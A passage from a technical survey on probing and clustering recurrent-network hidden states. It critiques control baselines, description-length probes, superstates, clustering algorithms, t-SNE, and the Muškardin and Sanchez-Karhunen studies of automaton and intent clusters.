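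The scores differed between tasks in a way the averages don't show. On detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, a random echo state network reached 62.9%, InferSent 57.3% and SkipThought 69.4%. On detecting whether two clauses had been swapped, the scores were 60.3%, 65.8% and 68.9%, in the same order. Training helped most where word order mattered, as one would expect from parity, whose label depends on every symbol and not just the recent ones.

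The baseline must also have the same width as the trained network. Wieting and Kiela's simplest encoder pools word vectors and ignores their order. Randomly projecting them from 300 to 4,096 dimensions raised its accuracy at classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%. That gain comes from the number of dimensions, as expected from Cover's count.

An untrained network's accuracy varies with its random weights, so testing one network gives only one sample. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a preprint on using probes to detect whether a language model saw test questions in training, shows how much such variation can matter. Braun subtracts an estimated baseline from the probe's accuracy. His one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the baseline as exact, but 0.0745, above the usual 0.05 threshold, when he included the baseline's own variability. In his simulations, resampling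 the data without refitting the probe gave up to 9% false positives, while shuffling the labels and refitting gave 2%. These results are a reason to test several untrained and several trained copies of a recurrent network, and to fit a new probe to each.

### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how hard the labels were to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine both in one number, the description length. If Alice has the hidden states and their labels, and Bob has only the hidden states, the description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob all the labels.

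Their "online" code works in blocks. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a model, using log₂ K bits for each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent.

For example, 1,000 hidden states might each have one of two labels, with the first block of 100 labels taking 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the other 900 take 0.0145 bits each, and the total is 113 bits. If a probe does no better than chance for the first 800 examples and only then reaches 0.99, the total is 803 bits, even though the two probes could have the same final accuracy.

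The alternative "variational" code sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a probe that needs many precise weights costs more. Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and control labels, using a probe with two large hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Online code in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (no LSTM) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
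| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the first layer, accuracy differs by less than 6 points between real and random labels, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. The variational code gave a similar result, with 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. Neither code required the careful choice of probe size that selectivity requires.

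Repeated prefixes can make the description length misleadingly short. If each of the 63 short prefixes above gets a random label, a memorising probe uses bits to encode each prefix's label about once and then needs almost none for the remaining thousands of labels. The code would be very short even though the labels are random, so the analyst should remove repeated prefixes before measuring description length.

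### The dispute over strong probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that analysts should always use the best probe available, whereas all the controls above treat a powerful probe as a problem. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which a representation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, it makes no difference whether the representation encodes the label or the probe learned the task.

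They accept that if every input has its own vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the input does, so we learn nothing about the network by measuring that information. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Description length can be read as one such definition, since it measures the effort of extraction as well as the result.

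Pimentel and colleagues propose replacing control labels with control functions, which reduce the representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. They define the "gain" as the information in the full representation minus the information in the reduced one. For parts of speech, the transformer language model BERT gave higher estimates than the control in only five of eleven languages.

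Recurrent networks illustrate both the use and the limits of the gain. If the control function keeps only the last symbol, then over uniformly random strings of two or more symbols, "ends in 1" has a gain of zero, while parity can have a gain of one bit. But in exact arithmetic, the one-unit network also has a gain of one bit for parity, because it stores the whole string.

The two-unit parity network violates the assumption that every input has its own vector. Its hidden state contains only half a bit of information about the last symbol, so the gain is minus half a bit when the last symbol is the label. A strong probe is the right tool here. If even an unrestricted probe fails because identical vectors have different labels, the network has discarded the information needed to distinguish those labels. A restricted probe is better for testing whether a label is easy to read.

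Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute much of the problem to the data. They removed the test items that memorisation could solve and fitted ordinary linear probes to trained and untrained transformers. On the tagging dataset with 98% repetition, BERT then scored 81.6% and its untrained copy 17.4%. Trained encoders scored clearly higher on most of the 17 datasets, so the researchers doubt that measuring description length is necessary on large datasets. But in predicting whether two words are grammatically linked, linear probes on trained and untrained encoders scored within about 4 points of each other. The filter also mainly removes items that can be solved by knowing the word alone, which favours encoders that use context.

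The argument remains unsettled, but researchers still use the control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) adopts Hewitt and Liang's random tags unchanged, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. The review treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is too strong, because a label can be selective even in an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained LSTM. An analyst needs both selectivity and the untrained baseline because they test different things.

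### Probing five hundred regular languages

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) applied probes to automaton states. They generated about 500 random regular expressions, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and trained one recurrent network on each language. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. They made the other half by swapping or shuffling the symbols of accepted strings until the result fell outside the language. This balances the number of accepted and rejected strings, but not how often each automaton state occurs.

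They then recorded each hidden state with its automaton state and fitted two types of linear probe, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and two types of nonlinear probe, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and several small neural networks. The accuracy of the linear and nonlinear probes did not differ by a statistically significant amount. So a nonlinear code like the onion in the previous section is unlikely to explain the errors, unless the nonlinear probes were also unable to read it.

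Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the automaton grew. Part of the fall is expected, because more labels make the task harder. Michalenko and colleagues proposed that accuracy also falls because the networks treat several automaton states as one. To test this, they started from the full automaton, tried merging every pair of states, kept the merge that raised the probe's accuracy most, and repeated this until two groups remained. They call the merged groups "superstates" and the number of merges the "coarseness".

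A few merges were usually enough for high accuracy, and many had a natural interpretation. In a language of simplified email addresses, the first merges joined states that match any run of the letters a to d at different places in the address. In a language of dates, the first merges joined states at the same position in the string. The early merges were consistent across networks with different numbers of hidden units.

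### Labelling states and preserving transitions

Michalenko and colleagues define two measures because a probe can classify every state correctly without capturing the automaton's transitions between them. Let f be a probe that assigns an automaton state to each hidden state, let α map each automaton state to its superstate, and let δ be the automaton's transition function. At each step, the network reads a symbol a and moves from hidden state h to h′, while the automaton moves to its true state q′.

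- Decoding accuracy is how often α(f(h′)) = α(q′).
- Transitional accuracy is how often α(f(h′)) = α(δ(f(h), a)).

For transitional accuracy, the analyst decodes the current hidden state, runs the automaton one step from there, and compares the result with the decoded next hidden state. The analyst averages both measures over the steps of each string and then over strings.

The language without three consecutive zeros shows how decoding accuracy and transitional accuracy can differ. If we merge the states for one and two final zeros into a superstate, Some-zeros, and the probe always answers "one final zero" for both, its decoding accuracy on the three remaining groups is 100%. But after two zeros, a third zero should lead to the rejecting state, while from "one final zero" the automaton moves only to "two final zeros", so this transition always fails. Of the 1,024 strings of length ten,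 520 make this transition, once each, so transitional accuracy is 1 − 520/10,240, or 94.9%.

The error matters more than that figure suggests, because the failing step is the only way a string can leave the language. The merged machine is also no longer deterministic, because on a zero, Some-zeros can lead to itself or to the rejecting state. Such a machine conventionally accepts a string if any path ends in an accepting state, so this one accepts all 1,024 strings. Analysts should therefore report transitional accuracy separately for each pair of state and symbol.

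Transitional accuracy and decoding accuracy are useful only together. High transitional accuracy can be misleading on its own because the formula does not include the true state. In the all-ones language, a probe that always outputs "Broken" has a transitional accuracy of 100%, since Broken always leads to Broken. In parity, a probe that always swaps Even and Odd has a transitional accuracy of 100% and a decoding accuracy of 0%.

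### Do networks really use superstates?

Michalenko and colleagues acknowledge that any probe is more accurate when there are fewer labels. They compared their chosen merges of states with random merges, and the chosen ones recovered accuracy faster. The smaller number of labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test is weak because their procedure picks each merge for its effect on accuracy.

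A probe that ignores the hidden state would pass the same test. In the language without three consecutive zeros, a constant guess is right for 50.8% of the strings of length ten. Merging the two most common states raises this to 77.5%, while one random merge raises it to 59.0% on average. A second chosen merge raises it to 92.1%, above 90%, one of the thresholds Michalenko and colleagues used. A fairer comparison would run the same search on an untrained network and report balanced accuracy. The consistency between networks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because networks trained on the same language share label frequencies.

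Imperfect training is the other main rival explanation. A network that classifies every string correctly must represent different states of the minimal automaton with different hidden states, so only a network that makes mistakes can merge them completely. Michalenko and colleagues trained their networks to "a certain threshold accuracy", so the networks may have made mistakes. They also found that even overparameterized nonlinear probes never reached zero training error, and took this as support for merging. But a lookup table would reach zero training error unless identical vectors had different labels. Either some identical vectors did have different labels, in which case the networks must misclassify some continuation of the strings that produced them, or the probes did not fit the training data as well as they could have.

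The results of Muškardin and colleagues favour the second explanation. Logistic regression separated all the automaton states in most of their networks without any merging, and the less accurate networks had more mixed clusters. The two studies used different languages and networks, so the comparison is indirect.

An analyst can determine whether a single network has lost a distinction by taking two strings from different states in the same superstate and adding a distinguishing continuation to both, as in the previous section. In the email language, the two merged states might differ in whether the string already contains an @. If the network classifies both extended strings the same way, it has lost the distinction, and the superstate reflects a fault in the network. If it classifies both correctly, the hidden state contained the distinction and the probe failed to detect it.

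## Testing whether states form clusters

Testing the clustering hypothesis requires checking whether the hidden states fall into groups with relatively empty space between them, and whether the states in each group share a label. Either can be true without the other. The untrained one-unit network has clear groups, but they are unrelated to parity. In the strip of evenly spaced states, the two labels occupy separate parts of the strip, but the states don't form groups.

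### Three clustering algorithms

Researchers who extract automata from networks have used hierarchical clustering since at least 1994 and k-means since at least 1996, according to Ginn and colleagues. DBSCAN and mean shift, which find dense regions, are common alternatives.

For k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and their starting centres, which can be k of the hidden states. The algorithm then alternates between assigning each state to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its states, until the centres stop moving. These steps reduce the inertia, the sum of the squared distances between the states and their centres. The algorithm can stop before reaching the lowest possible inertia, so analysts usually run it from several sets of starting centres and keep the result with the lowest inertia. According to *Clustering*, a guide to the scikit-learn software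 library, inertia suits convex groups that spread equally in all directions and works poorly for elongated ones. Suppose the states form two parallel lines, each 10 long and 1 apart. With k = 2, inertia is lowest when the clusters cut both lines in half instead of separating the two lines.

DBSCAN needs a radius ε and a minimum number of neighbours, often 5:

1. Count the states within ε of each state, including the state itself. If there are at least 5, call it a core state.
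2. Put core states in the same cluster if they are within ε of each other, directly or through a chain of other core states.
3. Add any other state within ε of a core state to that core state's cluster.
4. Mark the remaining states as noise.

DBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, but it assumes that one radius suits the whole space. The states of the one-unit network with weight 0.4 form groups within groups, so the number of clusters depends on the radius. On the final states of all 1,024 strings of length ten, DBSCAN finds two clusters with a radius of 0.1, four with 0.05 and eight with 0.02, and all three results reflect real gaps between the states.

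Mean shift looks for peaks in the density of states. It needs only the radius of a window, called the bandwidth:

1. Centre the window on a state.
2. Move the window to the mean of the states inside it, and repeat until it stops.
3. Do this from every state. Where several windows stop close together, keep only one.
4. Assign each state to the nearest remaining centre.

Mean shift assumes that each group has a single peak when viewed at the scale of the bandwidth. A region of even density has no peaks, and there the algorithm can invent clusters. The strip of 20 states at intervals of 0.1 shows how differently the three algorithms treat the same data:

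| Algorithm | Setting | Result on the strip |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | any k from 1 to 20 | k clusters |
| DBSCAN | radius 0.15, minimum 5 | no clusters, all noise |
| DBSCAN | radius 0.22, minimum 5 | one cluster |
| Mean shift | bandwidth 0.22 | six clusters |

Mean shift finds six clusters in the strip because most windows never move. A window in the middle of the strip contains as many states to its left as to its right, so its mean is already at its centre. Six stopping points remain if the analyst keeps only those more than one bandwidth apart.

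K-means always returns k groups because it assigns every state to some centre, whether or not gaps separate the groups. Low inertia is not evidence of groups either, because the best possible inertia never rises as k increases and reaches zero when every state has its own centre.

### Are there groups at all?

The most direct evidence for groups is a gap between them. To look for one, the analyst can link the closest pair of states, then the next closest, and so on until all the states are connected. In the strip, every link is 0.1 long. If there are two groups, the link that joins them is much longer than the links inside them. A single stray state also produces a long link, so there should be many states on both sides of the gap.

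When a network has many hidden units, clusters are often easier to examine two at a time. The analyst projects the states of both clusters onto the line joining their centres and plots how many fall at each point along it. A gap between the clusters appears as a dip between the centres. To avoid being misled by chance, the analyst should compute the centres from half of the strings and plot the states from the other half.

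A score for the whole clustering is also useful, but only when compared with the score for unclustered data. Splitting the strip in two reduces its inertia by 75%, from 6.65 to 1.65, although the strip has no gap, so a reduction of that size is weak evidence of clusters here. If ten of the states were within 0.05 of −0.5 and the other ten within 0.05 of 0.5, the same split would reduce the inertia by more than 98%.

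The silhouette score has the same problem. For each state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its cluster, and let b be its average distance to the states in the nearest other cluster. The state's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all states. It ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values for compact, well-separated clusters. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, treat a score above 0.5 as a sign of high-quality clusters. But the strip scores 0.59 when k-means cuts it in half. Unclustered data usually score lower in more dimensions, so no single threshold works everywhere.

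The analyst can set a threshold for the clustering score by generating unclustered samples, for example 100, each with as many states as the real data. One option is to draw them from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real states, which preserves the overall shape of the cloud but has only one peak. The analyst clusters each sample with the same algorithm and settings and compares the scores. If the real states score higher than all 100 samples, their clustering is stronger than that shape alone would produce.

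Shuffling each unit's values independently can still leave clusters in the sample. Suppose two tanh units are always close to −1 or 1. After shuffling, the states still form up to four tight clusters, at the corners of a square. In this case, comparing the original states with the shuffled ones tests whether the units are related, not whether the states form clusters.

Resampling tests whether a clustering is stable. The analyst clusters the states from several random subsets of the strings and checks whether the same pairs of states end up together each time. If the states evenly fill a square, k-means with k = 2 can divide them equally well vertically or horizontally, so the result can change from one subset to the next. An unstable clustering should not be interpreted, but a stable one may still have no gaps between its clusters, as when k-means reliably cuts an evenly filled strip near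 its middle.

The repeated vectors from short prefixes can also create false clusters. Five copies of one vector are enough for DBSCAN to form a cluster at any radius, so the analyst should keep only one copy per prefix.

Passing these tests shows that groups exist, but not that training produced them, since untrained networks can have clusters too.

### Why t-SNE pictures are weak evidence

Papers often show clusters in a two-dimensional picture made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). For each state, t-SNE gives every other state a weight that falls with distance, and the weights add up to 1. It then places the points on a page so that weights computed from the distances on the page match the original ones as closely as possible. The weight of state j as a neighbour of state i is proportional to

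exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)

where d_ij is the distance between them. The scale σ_i depends on the perplexity, a setting that controls roughly how many neighbours count.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE picture can show clear groups when the data has almost none. Adding the same constant to every squared distance shrinks all of a state's weights by the same factor. This factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so the picture stays the same. For example, suppose states are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10 and about 10.4. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same pictures.

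Bergam and colleagues used this method to show that, for any clustered data set, other data sets have the same t-SNE pictures but arbitrarily weak clusters. The exact construction generally needs one dimension fewer than the number of points, so it cannot produce a set of 10,000 hidden states in 100 dimensions. But the proof still shows that clear groups in a t-SNE picture do not always mean clear groups in the data.

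t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues made two high-dimensional clusters disappear from the picture by adding a single point at the mean of the data set. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found real data sets with strong clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Tuning its settings or optimising it better did not help, because a picture could match the weights more closely and still show the clusters less clearly. Earlier proofs guarantee that t-SNE shows clusters that are sufficiently compact and well separated, but Yang and colleagues found that real data often violate these assumptions.

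Linear projections, such as a plot of the first two principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most), are easier to interpret. An orthogonal projection never lengthens distances, so groups separated by a gap in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. If the plot shows no gap, the states may still be separated along other directions.

Linear discriminant analysis can also produce plots, but it uses the labels to choose the directions that best separate them. Muškardin and colleagues used it for the illustrations in their 2023 preprint. Such a plot can help show where the labels are, but it is not an independent test of whether the states form groups.

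### Ambiguity

To compare clusters with state labels, Muškardin and colleagues use ambiguity. Let p_q be the share of states in cluster c that have label q, and let K be the number of labels. The ambiguity of the cluster is

amb(c) = −Σ p_q log_K p_q

with the sum over all labels that occur in the cluster. Taking logarithms to base K makes the maximum 1. The weighted mean multiplies each cluster's ambiguity by its number of states, adds the results and divides by the total number of states.

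For example, suppose there are two labels and two clusters:

| Cluster | States with label A | States with label B | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The weighted mean is (100 × 0.469 + 300 × 0)/400 = 0.117. The unweighted mean is 0.234, because it gives the small mixed cluster the same weight as the large pure one.

A weighted ambiguity of 0 means that every cluster has only one label, but the same label can be spread over many clusters. Giving every state its own cluster therefore always scores 0. Small clusters also have low ambiguity by chance. If two equally common labels are assigned at random, the expected ambiguity is 0 for clusters of one state, 0.5 for clusters of two and 0.83 for clusters of five.

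Analysts must therefore report the number of clusters along with the ambiguity. They can also shuffle the labels among the states, leave the clusters unchanged and compute the ambiguity again. If the ambiguity is no lower with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the clusters contain no evidence about the labels. The ambiguity is 0 in both cases when each state has its own cluster.

Ambiguity is also hard to compare between languages. With twelve labels, a 90–10 mixture of two of them scores only 0.131, and an even mixture scores 0.279. Uneven label frequencies also lower the score. In the language of strings made only of ones, about 90% of the hidden states from strings of length ten are labeled Broken, so a single cluster containing every state has an ambiguity of 0.469, even though it provides no information.

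A common alternative is normalised mutual information, which measures how much information the clusters and labels share and penalises extra clusters. Muškardin and colleagues rejected it because an impure clustering can score higher than a pure one. For example, if two equally common labels are divided into four equal, pure clusters, one standard version of the measure gives 0.67. Two equal clusters, each with 5% of its states from the wrong label, score 0.71. The four pure clusters are more useful for building an automaton because the analyst can merge them later. Reporting purity and the number of clusters separately avoids this problem.

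### The test on regular languages

Muškardin and colleagues tested the clustering hypothesis on 1,950 networks trained on 59 regular and 15 context-free languages. Of the regular languages, 54 came from randomly generated machines and five from earlier research, including a parity language and a model of a messaging server. The minimal automata had up to 12 states.

For each regular language, the researchers trained Elman networks with tanh and with ReLU units, LSTMs and GRUs, with two copies of each network at each of three sizes. The training data were 50,000 random strings of 1 to 15 symbols. They aimed for perfect accuracy on the 2,000 validation strings for three consecutive passes, partly because they expected longer training to encourage clusters. They kept the 1,350 of the 1,416 networks that had a task accuracy of at least 80%.

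They then clustered the hidden states from the validation strings. In the table, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton, and α is the bandwidth the software estimated from the data. "Perfect" means zero ambiguity. OPTICS is similar to DBSCAN but depends less on the choice of radius.

| Method | Setting | Perfect networks (of 1,350) | Mean weighted ambiguity | Mean number of clusters |
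|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | uses labels | 1,003 | 0.009 | – |
| Logistic regression | uses labels | 1,235 | 0.004 | – |
| K-means | k = n − 1 | 42 | 0.428 | 7.5 |
| K-means | k = n | 49 | 0.395 | 8.5 |
| K-means | k = 2n | 209 | 0.200 | 16 |
| K-means | k = 4n | 432 | 0.068 | 33 |
| K-means | k = 8n | 783 | 0.018 | 67 |
| DBSCAN | ε = 0.25 | 185 | 0.290 | 210 |
| DBSCAN | ε = 0.5 | 368 | 0.179 | 200 |
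| DBSCAN | ε = 1.5 | 639 | 0.050 | 99 |
| DBSCAN | ε = 2 | 514 | 0.110 | 69 |
| OPTICS | default | 16 | 0.134 | 156 |
| Mean shift | α | 84 | 0.878 | 1.4 |
| Mean shift | α/2 | 373 | 0.073 | 37 |
| Mean shift | α/4 | 1,296 | 0.011 | 136 |
| Mean shift | α/8 | 1,331 | 0.005 | 391 |

(The paper's main text gives the means for the two linear methods as 0.0009 and 0.0004, apparently by misprint. The largest value for logistic regression was 0.935, and one such network among 1,350 would by itself raise the mean to 0.0007.)

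Mean shift with the smallest bandwidth was perfect in more networks than either linear method, even though it did not use the labels. But it found up to 1,448 clusters in a sample of about 2,500 states, or fewer than two states per cluster. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that such clusters hardly group the states, which makes high purity trivial. The smallest bandwidth was also the only clustering setting that passed their statistical test of whether the weighted ambiguity was below 0.05 in at least 95% of networks. The setting α/4 is more informative, because it produced about a third as many clusters and was perfect in only 35 fewer networks.

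K-means with k = 8n is a better compromise between purity and size. It divided roughly 10,000 states into 67 clusters on average and was perfect in 58% of the networks. But its worst weighted ambiguity was 0.67, so an analyst cannot assume it will work on a particular network.

The 42 perfect results for k = n − 1 must come from samples of hidden states that lack at least one automaton state, because n labels cannot fit into n − 1 pure clusters. Some of the 49 perfect results for k = n may therefore also come from samples with fewer than n labels.

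The networks may have clusters despite the low count. In their 2023 preprint, Muškardin and colleagues also added noise to the weights of their hand-built networks, which start with one dense cluster for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. They retrained the networks and kept the 95 that reached 100% accuracy. K-means was perfect in only 3 of these with k = n, but in 90 with k = 6n. Setting k = n assumes one cluster per state, which poorly describes networks that store the latest symbol as well as the automaton state.

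A radius chosen for one set of networks can work poorly on another. DBSCAN was perfect in 80 of the 95 networks with ε = 0.5 but in only 42 with ε = 1.5. The larger radius worked better on the networks with ordinary starting weights.

The DBSCAN results may partly reflect how the researchers scored noise. Smaller clusters should be purer, but the weighted mean ambiguity rose from 0.050 to 0.290 as the radius fell from 1.5 to 0.25. At the smallest radius, the unweighted mean was only 0.003. This pattern would occur if all the noise states counted as one large, mixed cluster. For instance, if that cluster held half of the states and had an ambiguity of 0.6, and the other 209 clusters were pure, the weighted mean would be 0.3 and the unweighted mean 0.003. The paper does not explain how noise was scored, so the clusters that DBSCAN and OPTICS found may be purer than their scores suggest.

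GRUs had the lowest ambiguity and ReLU Elman networks the highest. The researchers suggest that tanh units may help form clusters because they saturate near −1 and 1, whereas ReLU values have no upper limit. In the 278 GRUs where linear discriminant analysis separated the states perfectly, the ambiguity of k-means clustering with k = 8n never exceeded 0.034.

### What the regular-language results support

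Low ambiguity with many clusters is good evidence that nearby hidden states usually have the same label. It is weaker evidence for gaps between groups of states, because if k-means cuts a continuous region into enough small pieces, most pieces will contain only one label, even if states with different labels are next to each other. Muškardin and colleagues compared clusters with labels but did not compare the hidden states with unclustered data or report the sizes of gaps.

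For the same reason, the improvement from k = n to k = 8n does not prove that each automaton state has several separate clusters. K-means also needs extra centres to cover one long or irregular group. The researchers conclude that the networks learn non-minimal representations. The clusters in the hand-built networks make this plausible, but confirming it would require finding gaps between the clusters that share a label.

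The study also lacks a separate comparison with untrained networks. Random automata often have short strings that lead to the same state from any starting state. After such a string, the label depends only on recent symbols, so an untrained network's clusters could match some labels too. The paper's best substitute is a plot showing that ambiguity fell as task accuracy rose during training, with rank correlations of −0.87 for an Elman network, −0.96 for an LSTM and −0.90 for a GRU. This suggests that training made the clusters purer, but it provides no baseline for the 1,350 networks. Muškardin and colleagues published the trained networks with their code, so other researchers could add a baseline.

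The paper describes no held-out states for the two linear methods, and it interprets zero ambiguity as separability on the sampled data. It therefore appears to score both methods on the states used to fit them, so the results measure separability in the sample, not accuracy on new strings. Cluster purity likewise applies only to the sampled strings.

The validation strings determined when training stopped and also supplied the hidden states. The analysis therefore focuses on strings that most of the networks had learned to classify correctly, and longer or unusual strings might give more mixed clusters.

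### The test on context-free languages

The results were much worse for the 600 networks trained on context-free languages. These included languages of correctly nested brackets and languages that require matching numbers of two symbols. The table compares the methods on the three sets of labels, with and without information about the stack:

| Method | Location only | Location and stack length | Location and top of stack |
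|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, perfect networks | 43 | 30 | 35 |
| K-means with k = 8n, perfect networks | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean shift with α/8, perfect networks | 260 | 81 | 66 |
| K-means with k = 8n, mean weighted ambiguity | 0.245 | 0.234 | 0.241 |

(The researchers enlarged n for the two sets of labels that include the stack. One appendix table has a caption for location and stack length, but its counts are those that the main text lists for location only. It also has an average of 5 clusters for k = n, which fits the number of locations.)

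On context-free languages, the mean ambiguity for k-means with k = 8n was more than ten times as high as on regular languages. Even mean shift, which found over 1,100 clusters on average, left most networks with mixed clusters. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the clustering hypothesis for context-free languages, and they advise against relying on clusters alone to simplify a network.

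The results show that these labels do not match the clusters, but the labels are less well founded than those for regular languages. A minimal finite automaton makes exactly the distinctions that a perfect network must make. A pushdown automaton has no unique minimal form of this kind, because its designer can often store the same information in either the location or the top stack symbol. An accurate network need not make the same choice as the designer.

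The labels are also coarse. In a language with two types of brackets, "(([" and "[([" leave stacks with the same length and the same top symbol, but they need different sequences of closing brackets. An accurate network must distinguish them, although they have the same label in all three sets. With two types of brackets there are 255 possible stacks of up to seven symbols, whereas k-means with k = 8n used an average of only 44 clusters for the location labels. Having too few clusters may therefore explain some of the mixing, but the mean shift results make it unlikely to explain all of it.

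The correlations between task accuracy and ambiguity, −0.802 for regular languages and −0.012 for context-free ones, are not directly comparable. All 600 context-free networks had an accuracy above 80%, while the plot for regular languages appears to include networks well below that. A narrow range of accuracies tends to weaken a correlation, and a few very inaccurate networks can strengthen one. A fairer comparison would include only networks with accuracy above 80% in both groups.

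### Clusters of sentence intents

Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues looked for clusters in Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs that they trained on natural language. They used SNIPS, a data set of 14,484 requests to voice assistants with seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. After reading a request, each network computes a linear score for every intent and chooses the intent with the highest score. The researchers applied k-means with k = 7 to the hidden states at the ends of the test sentences.

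The silhouette scores for nine configurations ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. (The study's text lists all scores as above 0.75, but its table includes lower values.) The cluster centres also pointed in nearly the same directions as the readout's weight vectors, with average cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction.

Part of this result follows from the network's design. With a linear readout and an accuracy above about 93%, each intent has its own region containing most of its sentences, whether or not the states form clusters. The alignment between centres and readout vectors is also unsurprising, because training rewards a high score for the right intent.

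The silhouette scores also show that the final states are considerably more compact than correct classification requires. The readout would work just as well if the states filled each region evenly up to its boundary. A score of about 0.77 means that a typical final state is roughly four times as far from the states in the nearest other cluster as from those in its own. In a GRU with 16 units, the cluster centres were 4.75 from the initial state on average, and the states were 0.75 from their centres.

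The study does not show that seven is the best number of clusters, because it reports results for no other value of k. It also does not compare the scores with those for unclustered data or untrained networks. The evidence that the clusters match the intents comes from coloured plots and the alignment with the readout, and the study does not report a measure of the match, such as ambiguity. A table counting the sentences of each intent in each cluster would show how closely they match.

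The researchers also clustered all the hidden states visited during the sentences, not just the final ones. The silhouette scores were only 0.49 to 0.54, lower than the 0.59 for the gapless strip, so they do not confirm the researchers' conclusion that the intents have distinct regions throughout the state space. Every sentence also starts from the same hidden state, so the early states cannot all separate by intent. The strong evidence for clusters is limited to the final states, where the network gives its answer.

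A second experiment shows more clearly that clustering and correct classification do not always occur together. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a data set of airline enquiries in which about 74% of the sentences ask about flights. They found that the hidden states for many rare intents overlapped in one dense region. They judged k-means unsuitable and calculated silhouette scores for the true intents instead. The F1 score in the table combines the share of an intent's sentences that the network identified with how often it was right when it chose that intent.

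| Intent | Test sentences | Silhouette score | Alignment with readout | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Aircraft | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Flight number | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Flight time | 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The states for sentences about aircraft are closer on average to another intent's states than to each other, but the readout still identifies six of the nine sentences. The states for sentences about flight numbers form a fairly distinct group, but the readout identifies only two of the eight sentences. The researchers attribute the first result to good alignment and the second to poor alignment.

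These cases have too few sentences to support estimates, so they serve only as illustrations. The researchers also list flight time as an intent that the network classifies well despite poor separation. But flight time has only one test sentence, and the silhouette of a single-state cluster is 0 by definition, so its score doesn't measure separation. The low F1 score for flight numbers shows only that the network's own readout failed. Fitting a new linear probe to the same hidden states would show whether a better readout could have separated flight numbers from the other intents.

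## Why training produces clusters, and when it does not

Hidden states can cluster for two reasons. When the weights are small, strings with the same last few symbols produce similar hidden states, whether or not the network has been trained. Training can also bring together the hidden states of strings that end differently but have the same correct outputs for any further input. Only this second kind of clustering shows that a network has learned the states of its task.

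### Telling the two causes apart

Call the correct answers on all of a string's continuations its future. Two strings have the same future exactly when they lead to the same state of the minimal automaton. The analyst can then compare two kinds of pairs:

- Pairs with the same ending but different futures, such as 110 and 010 for parity. They are close together if recent symbols form the clusters.
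- Pairs with different endings but the same future, such as 110 and 101. They are close together if the network groups strings by what they mean for the task.

Dividing the average distance for the second kind by the average for the first gives a ratio that does not depend on the overall scale of the hidden states. Here it is for the eight strings of three symbols, with the last two symbols as the ending:

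| Network | Same ending, different parity | Different ending, same parity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained one-unit network | 0.096 | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| Hand-built two-unit parity network | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The analyst should compute the ratio for the same network before and after training, on the same strings. If the ratio is much lower after training, training has regrouped the strings.

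The ratio need not reach zero. In the hand-built network, strings with an even number of 1s have different hidden states depending on whether they end in 0 or 1, because the last symbol enters the update directly. But 000 and 110 share a hidden state even though one ends in 00 and the other in 10. A cluster can therefore reflect the task without containing every string with that label.

This comparison requires a language with both kinds of pairs. The language of strings that end in 1 has no pairs of the first kind, because any two strings with the same ending also have the same future.

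### From a lookup table to an automaton

van Rossem and Saxe watched learned clusters form in their 100-unit ReLU network for parity. They trained it on every binary string of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. If two strings had hidden states closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all the states, they counted as one state of the automaton.

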